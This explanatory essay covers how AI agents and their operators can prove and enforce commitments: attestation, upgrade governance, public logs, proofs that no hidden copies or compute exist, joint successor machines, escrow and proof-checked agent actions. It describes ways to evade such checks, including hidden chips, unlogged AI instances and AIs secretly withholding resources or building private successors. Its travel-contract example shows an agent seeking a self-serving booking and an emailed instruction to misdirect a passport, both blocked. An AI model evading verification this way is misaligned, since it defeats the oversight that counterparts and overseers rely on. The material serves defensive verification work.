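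The extra delay is small enough for this purpose. Jin and colleagues report that their system added 34% to response times on average, mostly because of encryption and the network relays that an enclave needs. The increases on the four tasks ranged from 24.8% to 38.0%, though their simple average is closer to 30%. In the slowest case, a fact-checking tool took about 20 seconds instead of 16. Delays like these would easily be acceptable for a booking agent but too long for a program that trades in milliseconds.

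Jin and colleagues warn that guardrails can fail or be bypassed, and their warnings apply to each action as much as to the instance. They recommend that users demand proof of a guardrail that the wider community considers best practice, since most users can't judge one for themselves. If the booking agent's rule has a loophole, the company can exploit it a hundred times and provide a valid attestation quote each time.

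Clones are still a problem too, unless the cluster accepts only one instance's key or counts the company's total.

Per-action attestation also doesn't help when the program does nothing. A user can ignore an answer that comes without a proof, but the film studio that was promised a block of machines on Friday night has no similar remedy if the machines never arrive.

### Fixed programs and delayed upgrades

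If the cluster checks every booking, the principal can get around the agreement only by getting a new measurement accepted. The strictest rule is to allow one program and never change it. TEE_HEE's team couldn't alter their agent during the seven days before it released its credentials. Under such a rule, the counterpart doesn't have to worry about an upgrade between Wednesday and Friday.

If somebody finds a flaw in the program, the company can leave it running or switch it off, but can't repair it. Neither option suits a service that has to last. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, point out that critical vulnerabilities still turn up years after deployment and that weekly updates are common in cloud services.

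According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, researchers in 2025 used a forged quote to join Secret Network's test network and obtain the secret from which its keys derive. Networks have to respond to such attacks by being stricter about which machines they admit, even when the program itself needs no repair. A program bound forever to accept any valid Intel quote couldn't make that change.

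A company can reduce this drawback by keeping the program unchanged only for existing agreements. The old version would handle Friday's bookings, and a new version would handle any agreement made after the upgrade. A flaw in the old version would then last no longer than the agreements that depend on that version, in this case two days.

Another option is to allow upgrades only after a notice period, so that people who dislike the new version can leave. If the period is seven days and the counterpart checks on Wednesday that no upgrade is pending, none can take effect before the following Wednesday. The notice period has to be longer than the time between the counterpart's performance and the principal's.

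With only one day's notice, the company could announce a change on Wednesday night and have it running by Friday. A right to leave wouldn't help the counterpart, because it has nothing to withdraw. That right suits a customer who can take money out of an account before the new rules apply.

In an emergency, the flaw stays open for the whole notice period. If there is a 5% chance each day that someone exploits it, the chance over seven days is about 30%. The risk may rise after the announcement, because anyone who reads the corrected code can see what was wrong with the old version. The rule could let the company pause the agent immediately but still require notice before the company changes the code. A pause could also do harm, depending on what the agent has promised.

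### Upgrades that need other people's approval

Instead of waiting, the company could ask other people for permission. Microsoft uses this approach in CCF, a framework for services that several organisations govern together. Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations* explains that the members must decide to trust a new version of the code before any machine running it can join. According to *Code Upgrade*, the members register the new version's measurement through a proposal, and the operators can then add machines that run it.

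In one arrangement that Microsoft describes, the operators aren't members and can't update the code, so they can't apply security patches by themselves. They can propose a new machine when one fails, but they have to wait for a vote before it can join.

How long an urgent fix takes depends on how many people must agree. Suppose each of five members independently has an 80% chance of responding within an hour. If all five must approve, the company has a 33% chance of getting permission in that time. If any three are enough, the chance rises to 94%, but three friendly members are then also enough to release the company from its promise.

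The counterpart would be safest with its own veto over changes to the program. The two companies could then change it whenever both agreed, as they could an ordinary contract. But the counterpart could refuse to approve an urgent repair until the company offered it better terms.

How votes are allocated also matters. Oasis' *Consensus Governance* (2020) describes a blockchain on which anyone can propose an upgrade and validators vote in proportion to the stake assigned to them, so a principal with enough stake could approve its own upgrade.

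The counterpart also has to find out who can change the approval rule itself. Phala's documentation for the contracts that govern its key service lists functions to add and revoke permitted measurements, appoint a new administrator, and replace a contract's code. A person who can replace the code may be able to remove a waiting period or a vote.

Even an approved upgrade can leave two versions valid for a while. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025) describes a procedure in which the old version stays on the approved list until the new one is working properly. If the new one causes trouble, the operator withdraws it and keeps the old one. While both are approved, the company could choose which version to use for a booking, so the counterpart needs to find both acceptable.

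### Public logs

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues think urgent patches can't wait for every user to review them, so their proposal lets providers deploy new code quickly but requires them to leave a permanent record. A provider signs a statement containing the new version's hash and submits it to a public, append-only log. The log service checks the statement against its policy, which might require approved software libraries, and returns a signed receipt. Users' software connects to an enclave only if the enclave's code has a receipt.

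Requiring every version to have a receipt from a public log in order to work protects against a provider that secretly gives one user a version that spies on him. That version has to appear in the log, where an auditor can find it and prove who signed it. Receipts can also show that a version was still the latest one a day ago, so users can refuse to connect to an outdated version if a cloud operator delays or blocks an important update.

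The log's operator might show users one list and auditors another. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* describes a defence in which independent witnesses check that the log has only grown and sign its current state. Misuse of a witness's key is harder to detect, because witnesses keep no history of what they have signed.

Microsoft has built a log service of this kind, which itself runs in an enclave. IOActive's *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) lists the service's intended functions, including issuing receipts and applying registration policies before adding an entry.

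Apple uses such a log on a large scale in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles iPhone and Mac requests too demanding for the device itself. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the device encrypts each request so that it can be read only by servers whose attested measurements match a release in a public log. Nobody can remove a release from the log without detection. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log for consistency, download the software for each release and run it on a virtual machine.

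Apple can add a release of its Private Cloud Compute software without outside permission, so it can respond quickly to an emergency but can also deploy a harmful version just as quickly. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run on Google's cloud, with the protections there phased in over a summer preview. Apple devices still trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates come out first, so devices may use a release before outside researchers have examined it.

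If the booking company used a log like this, it could add a new agent on Thursday and use it on Friday. The counterpart would have excellent evidence of the breach, which might matter in court or to the company's next customer, but it would still have lost its Wednesday slot. To protect the counterpart in time, the log would need a waiting period before each new entry took effect, which would also delay urgent fixes.

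### Switching the machine off

None of these rules stops the company from turning off the machine, just as TEE_HEE's team could have unplugged theirs. A shutdown affects a commitment to do something differently from a commitment to refrain from something.

A promise to book no more than half the cluster is a promise to refrain. An agent that is switched off books nothing, so the promise still holds after a shutdown unless the shutdown gives the company another way to book. The shutdown would do that if the cluster gave customers their passwords back after their agents had been silent for a day. That might help a company whose machine had failed, but a dishonest company could unplug its agent on Wednesday night and book everything with the password on Friday.

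The restriction behind a promise to refrain should therefore stay in force by default. The simplest version keeps the company's account closed until Friday's peak hours are over, but this leaves an honest company with no machines if its server breaks. A less strict version lets the company use its password again but has the cluster enforce the limit of half. The company then has the same capacity whether it unplugs its agent or the agent fails.

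The company's promise to give the film studio a block of machines is a promise to act. If the studio stays off the cluster early on Friday evening and the company then unplugs its agent, the studio never gets its machines. The company has broken its promise without changing the program or sending a false quote.

The promised action should happen by default. For example, the company could place the block in escrow with the data centre before the studio gives anything up. The data centre would hand it over at ten o'clock unless the agent proved that the studio had used the cluster, so the studio would get its machines even if the agent sent nothing.

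A default that carries out the company's promise when its machine goes silent prevents cheating as well as one that punishes the company. Suppose performing is worth 3 to the company and escaping its promise is worth 5. Any default that leaves the company with 3 or less removes its reason to go silent. If the machine has a 5% chance of failing by accident, a default that leaves the company with nothing reduces its expected payoff to 2.85, while one that carries out the promise keeps it at 3.

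But if silence benefits the studio, the studio has a reason to cause it. It could use the cluster after all and then flood the agent's network connection to stop the proof from reaching the data centre. The agreement should give the agent enough time and more than one route to send its message, or have the cluster report the studio's usage directly.

Some promises to act can be designed so that a shutdown fulfils them. Apple promises that its servers will delete a user's data after answering. The servers are designed to delete it, but they also encrypt their data storage with new random keys at each restart and never save those keys. If a server is turned off before it deletes the data, the data becomes unreadable.

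Defaults like the ten o'clock handover and the end of Friday's restriction also depend on the time. If an agent is supposed to return the company's password after Friday's peak hours and relies only on the host machine's clock, an operator who controls that machine could set the clock forward on Thursday. The agent should get the time from the cluster or another source that the company can't alter. It should also include a random number in each request so that it can detect whether the company has delayed or replayed the answer.

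## Proving that no other copies are running

The cluster can block the booking company's other agents because every booking has to go through it, but a company can break many other promises without going through any such system. Suppose the two companies are also training competing AI models, and each agrees to pause training for a month. The booking company can train a model on any suitable machine it owns without anyone else accepting a signature first. Its counterpart would need to know that the company isn't running a training program anywhere, including copies of the one it says it has stopped.

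### Positive and negative proof

Attestation provides positive proof that a machine is running certain code. An auditor can extend this proof over time by comparing the machine's logs with the code and with the machine's visible behaviour. No number of positive proofs amounts to a negative proof, which would show that the company is running nothing else.

Suppose an honest company with 100 machines can convince its counterpart that it has no others by exchanging certain messages. A dishonest company with 101 machines can have 100 of them send the same messages at the same times and use the last one for training. The counterpart receives the same evidence from both companies, so no calculation can tell them apart. This holds for signatures, quotes and zero-knowledge proofs, since they concern only the data and computations that somebody presents. Examining the program doesn't help either,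 because copying a program leaves the original unchanged.

The counterpart doesn't know how much physical computing capacity the company has in total. If it did, it could subtract the capacity that the approved programs use and ask about the rest.

### Occupying spare capacity

One proposal is for the counterpart to occupy the company's spare computing capacity. If the company has capacity *A* and the agreed programs need *B*, the counterpart demands work that uses up the remaining *A* − *B*. The work should be hard to do but easy to check, such as searching for an input that produces a particular kind of hash.

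Suppose the company declares 100 machines. Sixty run its ordinary business under attestation, and 40 are spare. Each machine can try a billion inputs a second. The counterpart sends a random number and asks for an input that, combined with that number, gives a hash starting with 41 binary zeros. This takes about 2.2 trillion tries on average, or 55 seconds for the 40 spare machines, and the counterpart can check the answer by computing one hash. Because the time for a single search varies by chance, the counterpart would do better to set many easier puzzles and measure the overall rate. With 10,000 solutions, the measured rate will usually be within about 1% of the true one.

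If the company really has 100 machines, it now has none left for training. But if it has another 25 in a warehouse, it can run its business on 60, solve puzzles on 40 and train on 25. It will pass every time, just as an honest company would, because the puzzles only establish a minimum for its capacity. A pass therefore doesn't help the counterpart, who needs to establish a maximum.

The company could also free some of its declared machines. If it found a method that needed a fifth fewer operations, it could solve the puzzles on 32 machines and train on eight. If each machine could really try two billion inputs a second, 20 would be enough. A few specialised Bitcoin-mining chips might do the work of all 40. The proposal's author accepted that such tricks complicate matters and suggested the parties might have to standardise their hardware. That would make it harder to understate a machine's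 speed, but it wouldn't reveal the warehouse.

Another objection is that nobody would agree to waste so much capacity, or to be left with none in an emergency. The proposal was meant for very unequal parties, like a feudal lord who keeps his vassals too busy to plot and protects them in return, or for a short period during an important negotiation. At $2 an hour for each machine, occupying 40 machines for 30 days would use $57,600 worth of computing and produce nothing of value. Inspectors who had reliably counted the company's machines could instead unplug the spare ones and seal them. The puzzles are useful only if the counterpart knows the total but can't get anyone to switch the machines off.

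### Filling a device's memory

A program also needs memory, which is harder to fake than speed. A better algorithm may solve a puzzle with less work, but it can't store more random data than the device can hold.

A *proof of secure erasure* relies on this. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a protocol in which a device proves that it has wiped its memory. The checker sends enough random data to fill the memory, so the device has to overwrite everything else to store it. The checker then asks for randomly chosen blocks of the data. Perito and Tsudik introduced the idea as a first step towards installing software securely on simple devices that might be infected. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) recounts their argument that erasure is a form of attestation, because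 it too can guarantee that no malicious software is present.

Suppose a hidden program occupies a tenth of the device's memory. Each request has a one-in-ten chance of falling on a block that the device hasn't stored, so the device has a 0.5% chance of passing 50 requests. If the hidden program occupies only 1% of the memory, that chance rises to about 60%, and the checker has to make several hundred requests to be reasonably sure of detecting the program.

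The checker must know how much memory the device has, since the hidden program could be stored on a second memory chip. The device must also be cut off from other computers, or it could store the random data on one of them and fetch each block on request. Earlier protocols therefore required the checker to isolate the device, for example by jamming its radio or putting it in a metal cage.

Bursuc and colleagues replace isolation with a time limit. The checker asks for one block at a time and measures how long the answer takes. It sets the limit so that a device that must consult a distant helper will answer too late. They prove the protocol secure even if the helper has unlimited memory, as long as it is far enough away.

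Sending enough data to fill the device's memory can be slow, so in another of their protocols the checker sends only a short seed. The device uses the seed to compute and store a long series of values that depend on one another. If it discards some of them, it can't recompute them within the time limit. Shortcuts like this can weaken the guarantee. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several designs and finds that one with a formal security proof can erase the full memory, while one that requires less computation erases only a small fraction.

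An erasure proof also covers only the time when the protocol runs. The company could wipe a machine at noon and reload the training program five minutes later. The checker would have to watch what the company loads next, perhaps by requiring a quote from the newly installed program. This could prove that no other program is running on one machine of known size, whereas CloneBuster detects only clones on a machine. Extending the proof to a whole company would still require a list of all its machines.

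### Recording a data centre's work

Data centres that train AI models are easier to list than small devices, but wiping them every hour would leave no time for useful work. In his working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes letting the machines work and checking samples of their records afterwards. The draft is meant for an AI agreement between rival states that don't trust each other's chips.

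Inspectors would place a simple device called a network tap on each connection into and out of a group of machines containing perhaps a few hundred AI chips. The tap copies the traffic, computes hashes of it and sends only the hashes to the other state, while the owner keeps the traffic. The hashes commit the owner to those records, because substituting different ones later would change the hashes. The owner also receives a copy of everything the tap sends, so it can check that the tap isn't leaking secrets.

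Later, the other state picks hashes at random, and the owner puts the matching records into a sealed computing facility on its own site. At least three separate computers there, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, rerun the recorded work. They check that it produces the recorded output and that the agreement allowed it. If their results match, the facility releases a minimal result, such as the list of hashes checked.

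The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If a share *p* of the records breaks the rules and every check is accurate, the chance of finding at least one violation in *n* random checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of the records break the rules, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding a violation. At 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks.

Cankaya also considers replacing the sealed facility with zero-knowledge proofs. In his example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day with a fairly small model. Using 100 of those chips to produce proofs would allow about 11,000 checks a day. If none failed, the other state could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules, which could still be nearly five million requests a day.

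Sampling traffic doesn't directly reveal a training program that stays inside the group and sends nothing out. Cankaya describes two further defences against this. The first compares the machines' capacity with the work they have demonstrably done. A large gap would suggest a hidden program. He says others are still working on this method. The second fills the group's memory with random data and then asks for samples of it, much as in a proof of secure erasure. A half-trained model would then be lost unless somebody had already moved it out past the taps.

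He estimates that wiping the working memory of a whole group would take tens of minutes, and wiping its disks would take hours. A server could cheat by fetching the random data from a neighbour, which takes one or two microseconds, compared with at most about 0.2 microseconds to read its own memory. To his knowledge, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can detect this difference between servers, so inspectors might have to unplug the cables.

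Much of this remains untested, and some commenters on the online version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* doubted that it would work. One argued that rerunning computations exactly would force owners to freeze or rebuild all their software. Cankaya replied that the usual programs for running finished models already give identical results under fixed conditions, and the commenter agreed about those programs. Training is harder to check. Cankaya suggested starting with finished models and auditing them after training until better methods exist, but such an audit would come too late to enforce a one-month pause.

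Readers also worried about false alarms, because AI systems would have to judge whether some of the sampled work was allowed. If they wrongly flagged 0.1% of lawful records, 10,000 checks would produce about ten false alarms, give or take three. A cheat who broke the rules in 0.03% of the records would add about three more, which would be hard to notice. Investigators would need a way to tell real violations from mistakes, and the draft does not specify one.

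### Machines that nobody declared

The most basic objection in the comments was that the system governs only the machines enrolled in it. If a government and its companies can secretly build a data centre, they can train there while following every rule in the declared ones. Strict monitoring could encourage this, because unmonitored machines would be cheaper and easier to use. Cankaya agreed that the system needs reliable tracking of chips, but treated this as a separate and mostly political problem.

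Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem at length in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They point out that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, while proving that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence of many kinds. They propose having states declare their facilities, looking for omissions by other means, and using the fact that the supply of advanced chips is finite.

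For example, suppose the known factories have made a million chips of a certain kind. Inspectors find 950,000 in declared data centres and confirm that 30,000 have been scrapped. Secret data centres can then have at most the remaining 20,000, plus any made in secret factories. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that secret production could make such a count misleading, but they add that a rough estimate may still be possible, because the more money and skilled labour a country puts into its known factories, the less it has for hidden ones. Powerful gaming chips are another gap, since some are nearly as capable as specialised chips and far more people own them.

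Electricity use offers an independent check. If each of the 20,000 missing chips needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, together they need 28 megawatts. Harack and colleagues say that even coarse information about a country's power supply can help reveal undisclosed data centres, though not what those centres are computing. But if the owner divided the chips among 200 buildings, each would need only 140 kilowatts, which is much harder to notice. Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. States may also refuse to share detailed maps of their power grids with a rival.

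Future chips could be easier to track. Harack and colleagues mention the proposed Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or flexHEG, which would put a secure processor beside each AI chip to enforce agreed rules. They also discuss chips that need a regularly renewed licence to work at full capacity. If the secure processor enforced such a licence, a chip that disappeared from the register would soon lose most of its value, and inspectors wouldn't have to find it. A missed renewal could prompt a visit, but it would be weak evidence of cheating because AI chips often break down.

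This wouldn't affect chips that already exist or that a secret factory makes without the secure processor. Harack and colleagues expect that new features on AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's supply, even if governments accepted them. They think separate monitoring devices in data centres could be introduced sooner, perhaps within months. They judge that states couldn't verify rules about data-centre computing in 2025, but could after about five years of serious effort.

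### An AI that asks about its other instances

An AI can also be the counterpart and its developer the principal. Suppose the AI agrees to work under tight restrictions because the developer has promised to treat all the AI's instances alike. The AI doesn't know whether the developer is giving other instances different instructions, or testing one of them until it fails. Researchers might even break the agreement unknowingly by running an experiment on some instances.

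One suggestion is a public program that specifies how the developer creates instances and what information and instructions each one receives. The AI could read the program before agreeing. The program could also record every new instance in a log, together with a hash of its instructions, and each instance could look for its own entry. But this would only prove which instances the program created, without ruling out others. A developer that has the model's files can start another instance without using the program and show that instance a forged log.

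To prevent this, the developer would have to give up its ability to run the model any other way. It could encrypt the files with a key that only the public program holds, but it would also have to prove that it hadn't kept an unencrypted copy. As with the booking key, this is easier to prove if the files have never been outside an enclave, which would require training the model in one.

An outside auditor could check a sample of the developer's records, much as Cankaya proposes for states. If the developer treated one instance in 1,000 differently, 3,000 accurate checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it treated one in 10,000 differently, the chance would fall to 26%. Sampling can show that unequal treatment is rare, but not that it never happens, which is what the developer promised. It might be better for the developer to promise something an auditor can check, such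 as choosing instances for difficult tests by a public lottery in which each has the same chance.

### When a full account is worth having

A list of machines will almost never be complete. Whether this matters depends on how much computing power remains unaccounted for and how much a violation would need.

Suppose a useful training run would take 50,000 chips one month, and 20,000 chips are missing. The missing chips would need two and a half months, so they could finish the run during a one-year pause but not during a one-month pause. If better methods halved the computing needed, the run would take about five weeks, and even the one-month pause would be barely safe.

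The same 20,000 chips could undermine an agreement about running a finished model far more. If each copy needed eight chips, they could run 2,500 copies from the first day. A second booking agent needs only one ordinary machine. No inventory could rule out a second agent, because it would have to include every laptop and rented server the company could use.

Cankaya thinks that monitoring will have to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware to be acceptable, and ideally less than 1%. For a billion-dollar data centre, those limits are $100 million and $10 million. Governments that fear a rival's AI might be willing to pay this much, but two companies that want to share a cluster at peak hours would not. In the cluster game, cooperation is worth 2 more to each company than mutual defection, so a check that reduces either company's payoff by more than 2 leaves that company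 worse off than no agreement. That reduction includes the harm from any secrets that inspectors learn. Harack and colleagues note that armed forces may refuse to reveal where their chips are even if they are keeping to the agreement.

Many agreements don't need a full account. With the cluster's payoffs, a counterpart that began 20% confident needed only a check that caught half of all cheats. If cooperating with a defector gave it −5 instead of 0, the check could miss only about one cheat in 12. For a large training run, a rough count of chips and the electricity bills might meet the looser standard, but the stricter one would probably require inspections and continuous monitoring.

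For the cluster, controlling the account is far easier than looking for copies. Where nobody controls access, the companies could limit their promises to ones that take a lot of scarce hardware to break, or they could jointly build a successor to act for both of them, although its owners could still run other programs. Promises that can be broken with one rented server need some other support.

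## Enforcing the terms outside the principal's control

A rented server can break a promise only if it can still do something that affects the counterpart. If the booking company has handed over the money, keys and booking rights covered by an agreement, no other agent it runs can use them. It could hand them to a machine that both parties built, an escrow service, or a program that checks every action before carrying it out.

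### A jointly built replacement

Tim Freeman proposed a way for one AI, A, to prove to another, B, which program it runs. A could show B one program and run a different one, so A agrees to let a new machine, A′, take its place. A and B both monitor the construction of A′ and see that it will run the agreed program. Then A gives A′ all its resources and shuts down.

B gets direct evidence of the program and doesn't have to rely on a chip maker's signature. A also gives up its means of acting, which an attestation quote doesn't require. If A hands over everything, it has no override left.

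Wei Dai extended the idea in 2009. In his version, B also gives its resources to the new machine and shuts down, so a single machine acts for both. Dai thought this needed no technology beyond what Freeman's proposal assumed, and that it would let AIs enforce agreements without a court. The AIs would still have to bargain over the machine's program, but Dai assumed that they could agree.

### Which agreements the machine can enforce

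The merge game is a simple model of this arrangement. Each of the two companies submits a joint plan, which specifies a move for each company, and a fallback move for itself. If the plans match, both companies get the result of the plan. If the plans differ, each company plays its fallback.

In the cluster, both companies can submit the plan "both cooperate" with the fallback "defect", and each gets 3. A company that submits a different plan faces the other's fallback and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

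The merge game can support any outcome that gives each player at least its security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the cluster this is 1, which a company can always get by defecting. A plan that gave one company 5 and the other 0 would fail, because the second company could submit a different plan and get at least 1. When a plan gives both companies at least 1, a company that deviates can be held to 1 by the other's fallback.

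The plan can also be a lottery in which the principal takes the whole cluster with probability two-thirds and shares it otherwise. The principal then gets about 4.33 on average and the counterpart gets exactly 1. The merge game can enforce this plan too, so an enforceable agreement isn't necessarily fair.

Tennenholtz's game, in which the players swap source code, supports the same outcomes. Any plan from the merge game can be written as a program that follows the plan if the other program is identical and plays the fallback otherwise. Programs can also run a lottery. Each company adds a secret 0 or 1 to its program, and the shared code gives the cluster to the principal if the sum is even and to the counterpart if it is odd. If a company picks its number at random, the other can't bias the result.

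This works only if the companies submit their programs at the same time, since whoever saw the other's number first could choose the winner. A merged machine can draw the lottery itself if both companies trust its random numbers.

### Making the transfer safe

After the companies have built the machine, each still has to decide whether to hand over its resources. One critic pointed out that if each AI replaces itself separately, one has to go first, and compared this to two people promising to hang up the phone on the count of three.

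Dai's answer was to put a fallback in the joint machine's program. The machine cooperates only if both sides transfer. If only one side does, the machine acts for that side exactly as that side would have acted for itself, which in the cluster means defecting.

| | Counterpart transfers | Counterpart keeps its resources |
|---|---|---|
| Principal transfers | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Principal keeps its resources | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

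A company never does worse by transferring, and does better if the other transfers too. It also doesn't matter who goes first.

The fallback is safe only if the resources are worth as much to the machine as they were to their owner. A company might have a licence that it can't assign to anyone else, or an obligation that a customer expects it to fulfil itself. Transferring the resources in small instalments doesn't solve this, although it limits how much the company can lose at once.

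### What the principal keeps back

The table also assumes that a company transfers either everything or nothing. Suppose the booking company transfers its known account but keeps a second one that it opened under another name. The machine detects a transfer from each side, so it cooperates. The company then uses the second account to book the rest of the cluster and gets 5, while its counterpart gets 0.

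Critics of joint construction have raised the same problem for AIs. One of the AIs could fail to shut down, or secretly build another successor that works for it alone. A defender replied that watching a machine being built on neutral ground is easier than inspecting a rival on its own premises, where the rival controls what visitors see. That is a good reason to trust the new machine's program, but watching the construction doesn't reveal what either side has elsewhere.

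The defender also argued that the successor would outcompete the originals because it could cooperate with both. The strength of this advantage depends on what the originals have kept and how long the contest lasts. If two AIs have 100 machines each and one holds back ten, the successor has 190 machines against ten and should win a long contest, but if that AI holds back 60, the successor has only 140. The contest in the cluster would not be long, because one hidden account is enough to take all the capacity on Friday.

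An old AI that keeps running is fairly harmless if it has no money, accounts or machines beyond the one it runs on. Some assets, such as passwords, are easy to copy, so the safest assets to transfer are those that an independent party registers, such as money at a bank or an account at the cluster. The counterpart can check that the register lists the new machine as the only holder, without having to search for hidden hardware. The cluster would also have to prevent one customer from opening several accounts.

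A company of people can't shut itself down the way an AI might, but it can put assets into a joint venture. A more radical option is an organisation that consists largely of public code on a blockchain. Buterin (2015), in *Superrationality and DAOs*, argued that outsiders could read such an organisation's whole decision procedure, so it couldn't secretly plan to cheat them. He called this a crazy idea and didn't claim it was even probably right. He also conceded that simpler organisations of this kind would often depend on upgrades from an outside process, which could cheat. Participants can also still do business outside the organisation.

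### Giving up options in turn

Two companies that can't build a joint machine might instead take turns giving up some of their possible moves, then play the game that remains. Yuan Deng and Vincent Conitzer call this a disarmament game.

In the cluster, a company could ask the operator to delete its right to book more than half. If the principal does this first, the counterpart gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by keeping and using its right. The principal can foresee this, so it doesn't go first.

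Smaller concessions can work better. Suppose the cluster's operator can limit the probability that each company defects. Both limits start at 100%, and the companies take turns cutting their own limit by a tenth of its current value. Each company still defects as often as its limit allows. If *x* is the principal's limit and *y* the counterpart's, the principal's expected payoff is 3 + 2*x* − 3*y* − *xy*.

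The principal's first cut, to 90%, reduces its payoff from 1 to 0.9. When the counterpart makes the same cut, the principal's payoff rises to 1.29. If they continue cutting, both payoffs approach 3. A counterpart that stopped after the principal's first cut would get only 1.4, so it does better by continuing.

With these payoffs, no cut should exceed a third. If each company halved its limit, the other would soon have more than 3 and would do better to stop. There must also be no known last cut, or the exchange would unravel backwards from it, as a deal in instalments does. Alternatively, the companies could use a form that deletes both rights at once, and only if both have signed it.

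### An escrow that ignores who is asking

Suppose the film studio wants to rent 40 of the booking company's machines for eight hours on Friday night, at $2 an hour for each machine. The studio doesn't want to pay $640 in advance, and the company doesn't want to provide the machines first and hope for payment. They choose an escrow program that neither can change, and the studio deposits the $640 with these rules:

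1. If the data centre's records show that all 40 machines ran the studio's jobs for eight hours, pay $640 into the company's account.
2. If the records don't show this by noon on Saturday, return the money to the studio.
3. After either payment, close the escrow.

On Saturday morning the company's agent, two clones of it and another agent with different code each ask for the money. The escrow checks the data centre's records when it gets the first request. If the machines ran, it pays the company's account and closes, and the other three requests get nothing. If the machines didn't run, all four requests fail. The escrow needs no quote from any of the agents, because its rules don't depend on which agent is asking.

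Clones could defeat the agent that counted its own promises, but here the escrow keeps the only record of whether the company has been paid. The company could start another copy of the escrow program, but that copy would hold no money.

The money in the escrow doesn't stop the company from promising the same 40 machines to the weather service. To prevent that, the company would also have to deposit the right to use the machines, and the data centre would have to refuse a second deposit of the same right. The studio also relies on the data centre's records, and if the company runs the data centre, it can write whatever record the escrow requires.

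To enforce the original agreement about the cluster, each company could deposit with the cluster its right to book more than half of the capacity. The cluster would hold both rights until the peak hours ended, or return the first immediately if the second didn't arrive. While it held both, neither company could book more than half through its account, whichever agents it ran.

### Requiring a proof for every action

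Simple rules are enough for one payment, but an agent that books hotels, handles documents and spends money within a budget can break an agreement in many more ways. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes making such an agent prove that each action is allowed before the action can take effect.

In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract sets a budget of €2,000, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate. A program called the Airlock holds the passport and a separate €300 fee. The agent works inside the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through the tools the contract provides.

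Each time the agent wants to use a tool, it must submit a formal proof with its request. Let *C* be the contract's rules and *v* what the agent can see. The tool comes with a model *D* of its possible effects, where *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) means that a request *i* made in state *s* could lead to state *s*′ at some point while the tool is running. For every active state *s* that fits *v* and satisfies *C*, the agent must prove two things:

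- The model allows at least one *s*′, so it does cover this request.
- Every *s*′ that the model allows also satisfies *C*.

Without the first condition, a request that the model didn't cover would pass automatically, because there would be no possible outcomes to break the rules. The proof also has to allow for changes that happen while the Airlock checks it.

Say the agent has already committed €900. A booking that can't cost more than €1,100 including fees keeps the total within €2,000, so a proof exists. If the agent can't see whether an earlier booking has added another €50, its proof has to cover both possibilities, and the most it can commit is €1,050. The Airlock only has to verify these proofs with a small checker, which is usually far easier than finding them.

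Ciliberto and colleagues describe a session in which the agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays it a commission. The Airlock rejects the request because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for a rating from the AI model that both sides chose when they signed, and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same rating because the Airlock keeps the first answer. Later, the agent receives an emailed instruction to send the passport to a different address, and that request fails too. The agent can collect the €300 only after it books all three nights and obtains the visa, but it then needs no further approval from the family.

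Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's rules hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. They also prove that the agency can collect the fee only when the goal holds. If the contract has a deadline, either payment or termination must begin by then. They have checked the proofs in Lean. The guarantees depend on seven assumptions:

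| Assumption | What it requires in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The proof checker is sound | It never accepts a proof of a false statement |
| The tools' models cover everything that can happen | A booking never commits more than its model allows |
| The contract starts and waits safely | The Airlock starts only once it has the fee and passport, and ends the contract in time |
| The Airlock follows its program | Nobody can change a payment after the check |
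| The records describe the world correctly | Hotels can't charge more than the recorded total |
| The rules express what the parties want | The contract doesn't allow a useless trip, such as one with mismatched dates |
| The Airlock isolates the agent | The agent has no other route to the family's money or passport |

These assumptions don't require the agent to be honest, but several concern companies the family doesn't control. The proof also can't make the agency do its job. If the agent books nothing, the family gets its €300 back but has no trip. Ciliberto and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people can write suitable contracts, or whether agents can find the proofs quickly and cheaply enough.

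### Actions that bypass the gate

The isolated agent includes its model, the code that runs it and any process they start. It doesn't include the travel agency's staff or the other agents the agency runs elsewhere. Ciliberto and colleagues keep assets in the Airlock's custody to protect them from these other parties.

For payments, the Airlock holds the credentials and records each instruction before sending it, because the payment provider might charge the account as soon as the message arrives. It never deletes an instruction, even if the provider doesn't reply. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the record covers every instruction sent, as long as nobody else can change the record or issue instructions. The agency's other agents can't spend the family's money because they don't have the credentials, and the family doesn't need to know how many there are.

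Putting the booking company's agent in an Airlock would achieve nothing if the company kept the password to its cluster account. An accurate model would have to allow for the company booking the whole cluster at any moment. The agent then couldn't prove that even a harmless booking would keep the agreement intact, and the contract couldn't safely start. If only the Airlock controlled the account, as with an exclusive key, other agents would no longer matter.

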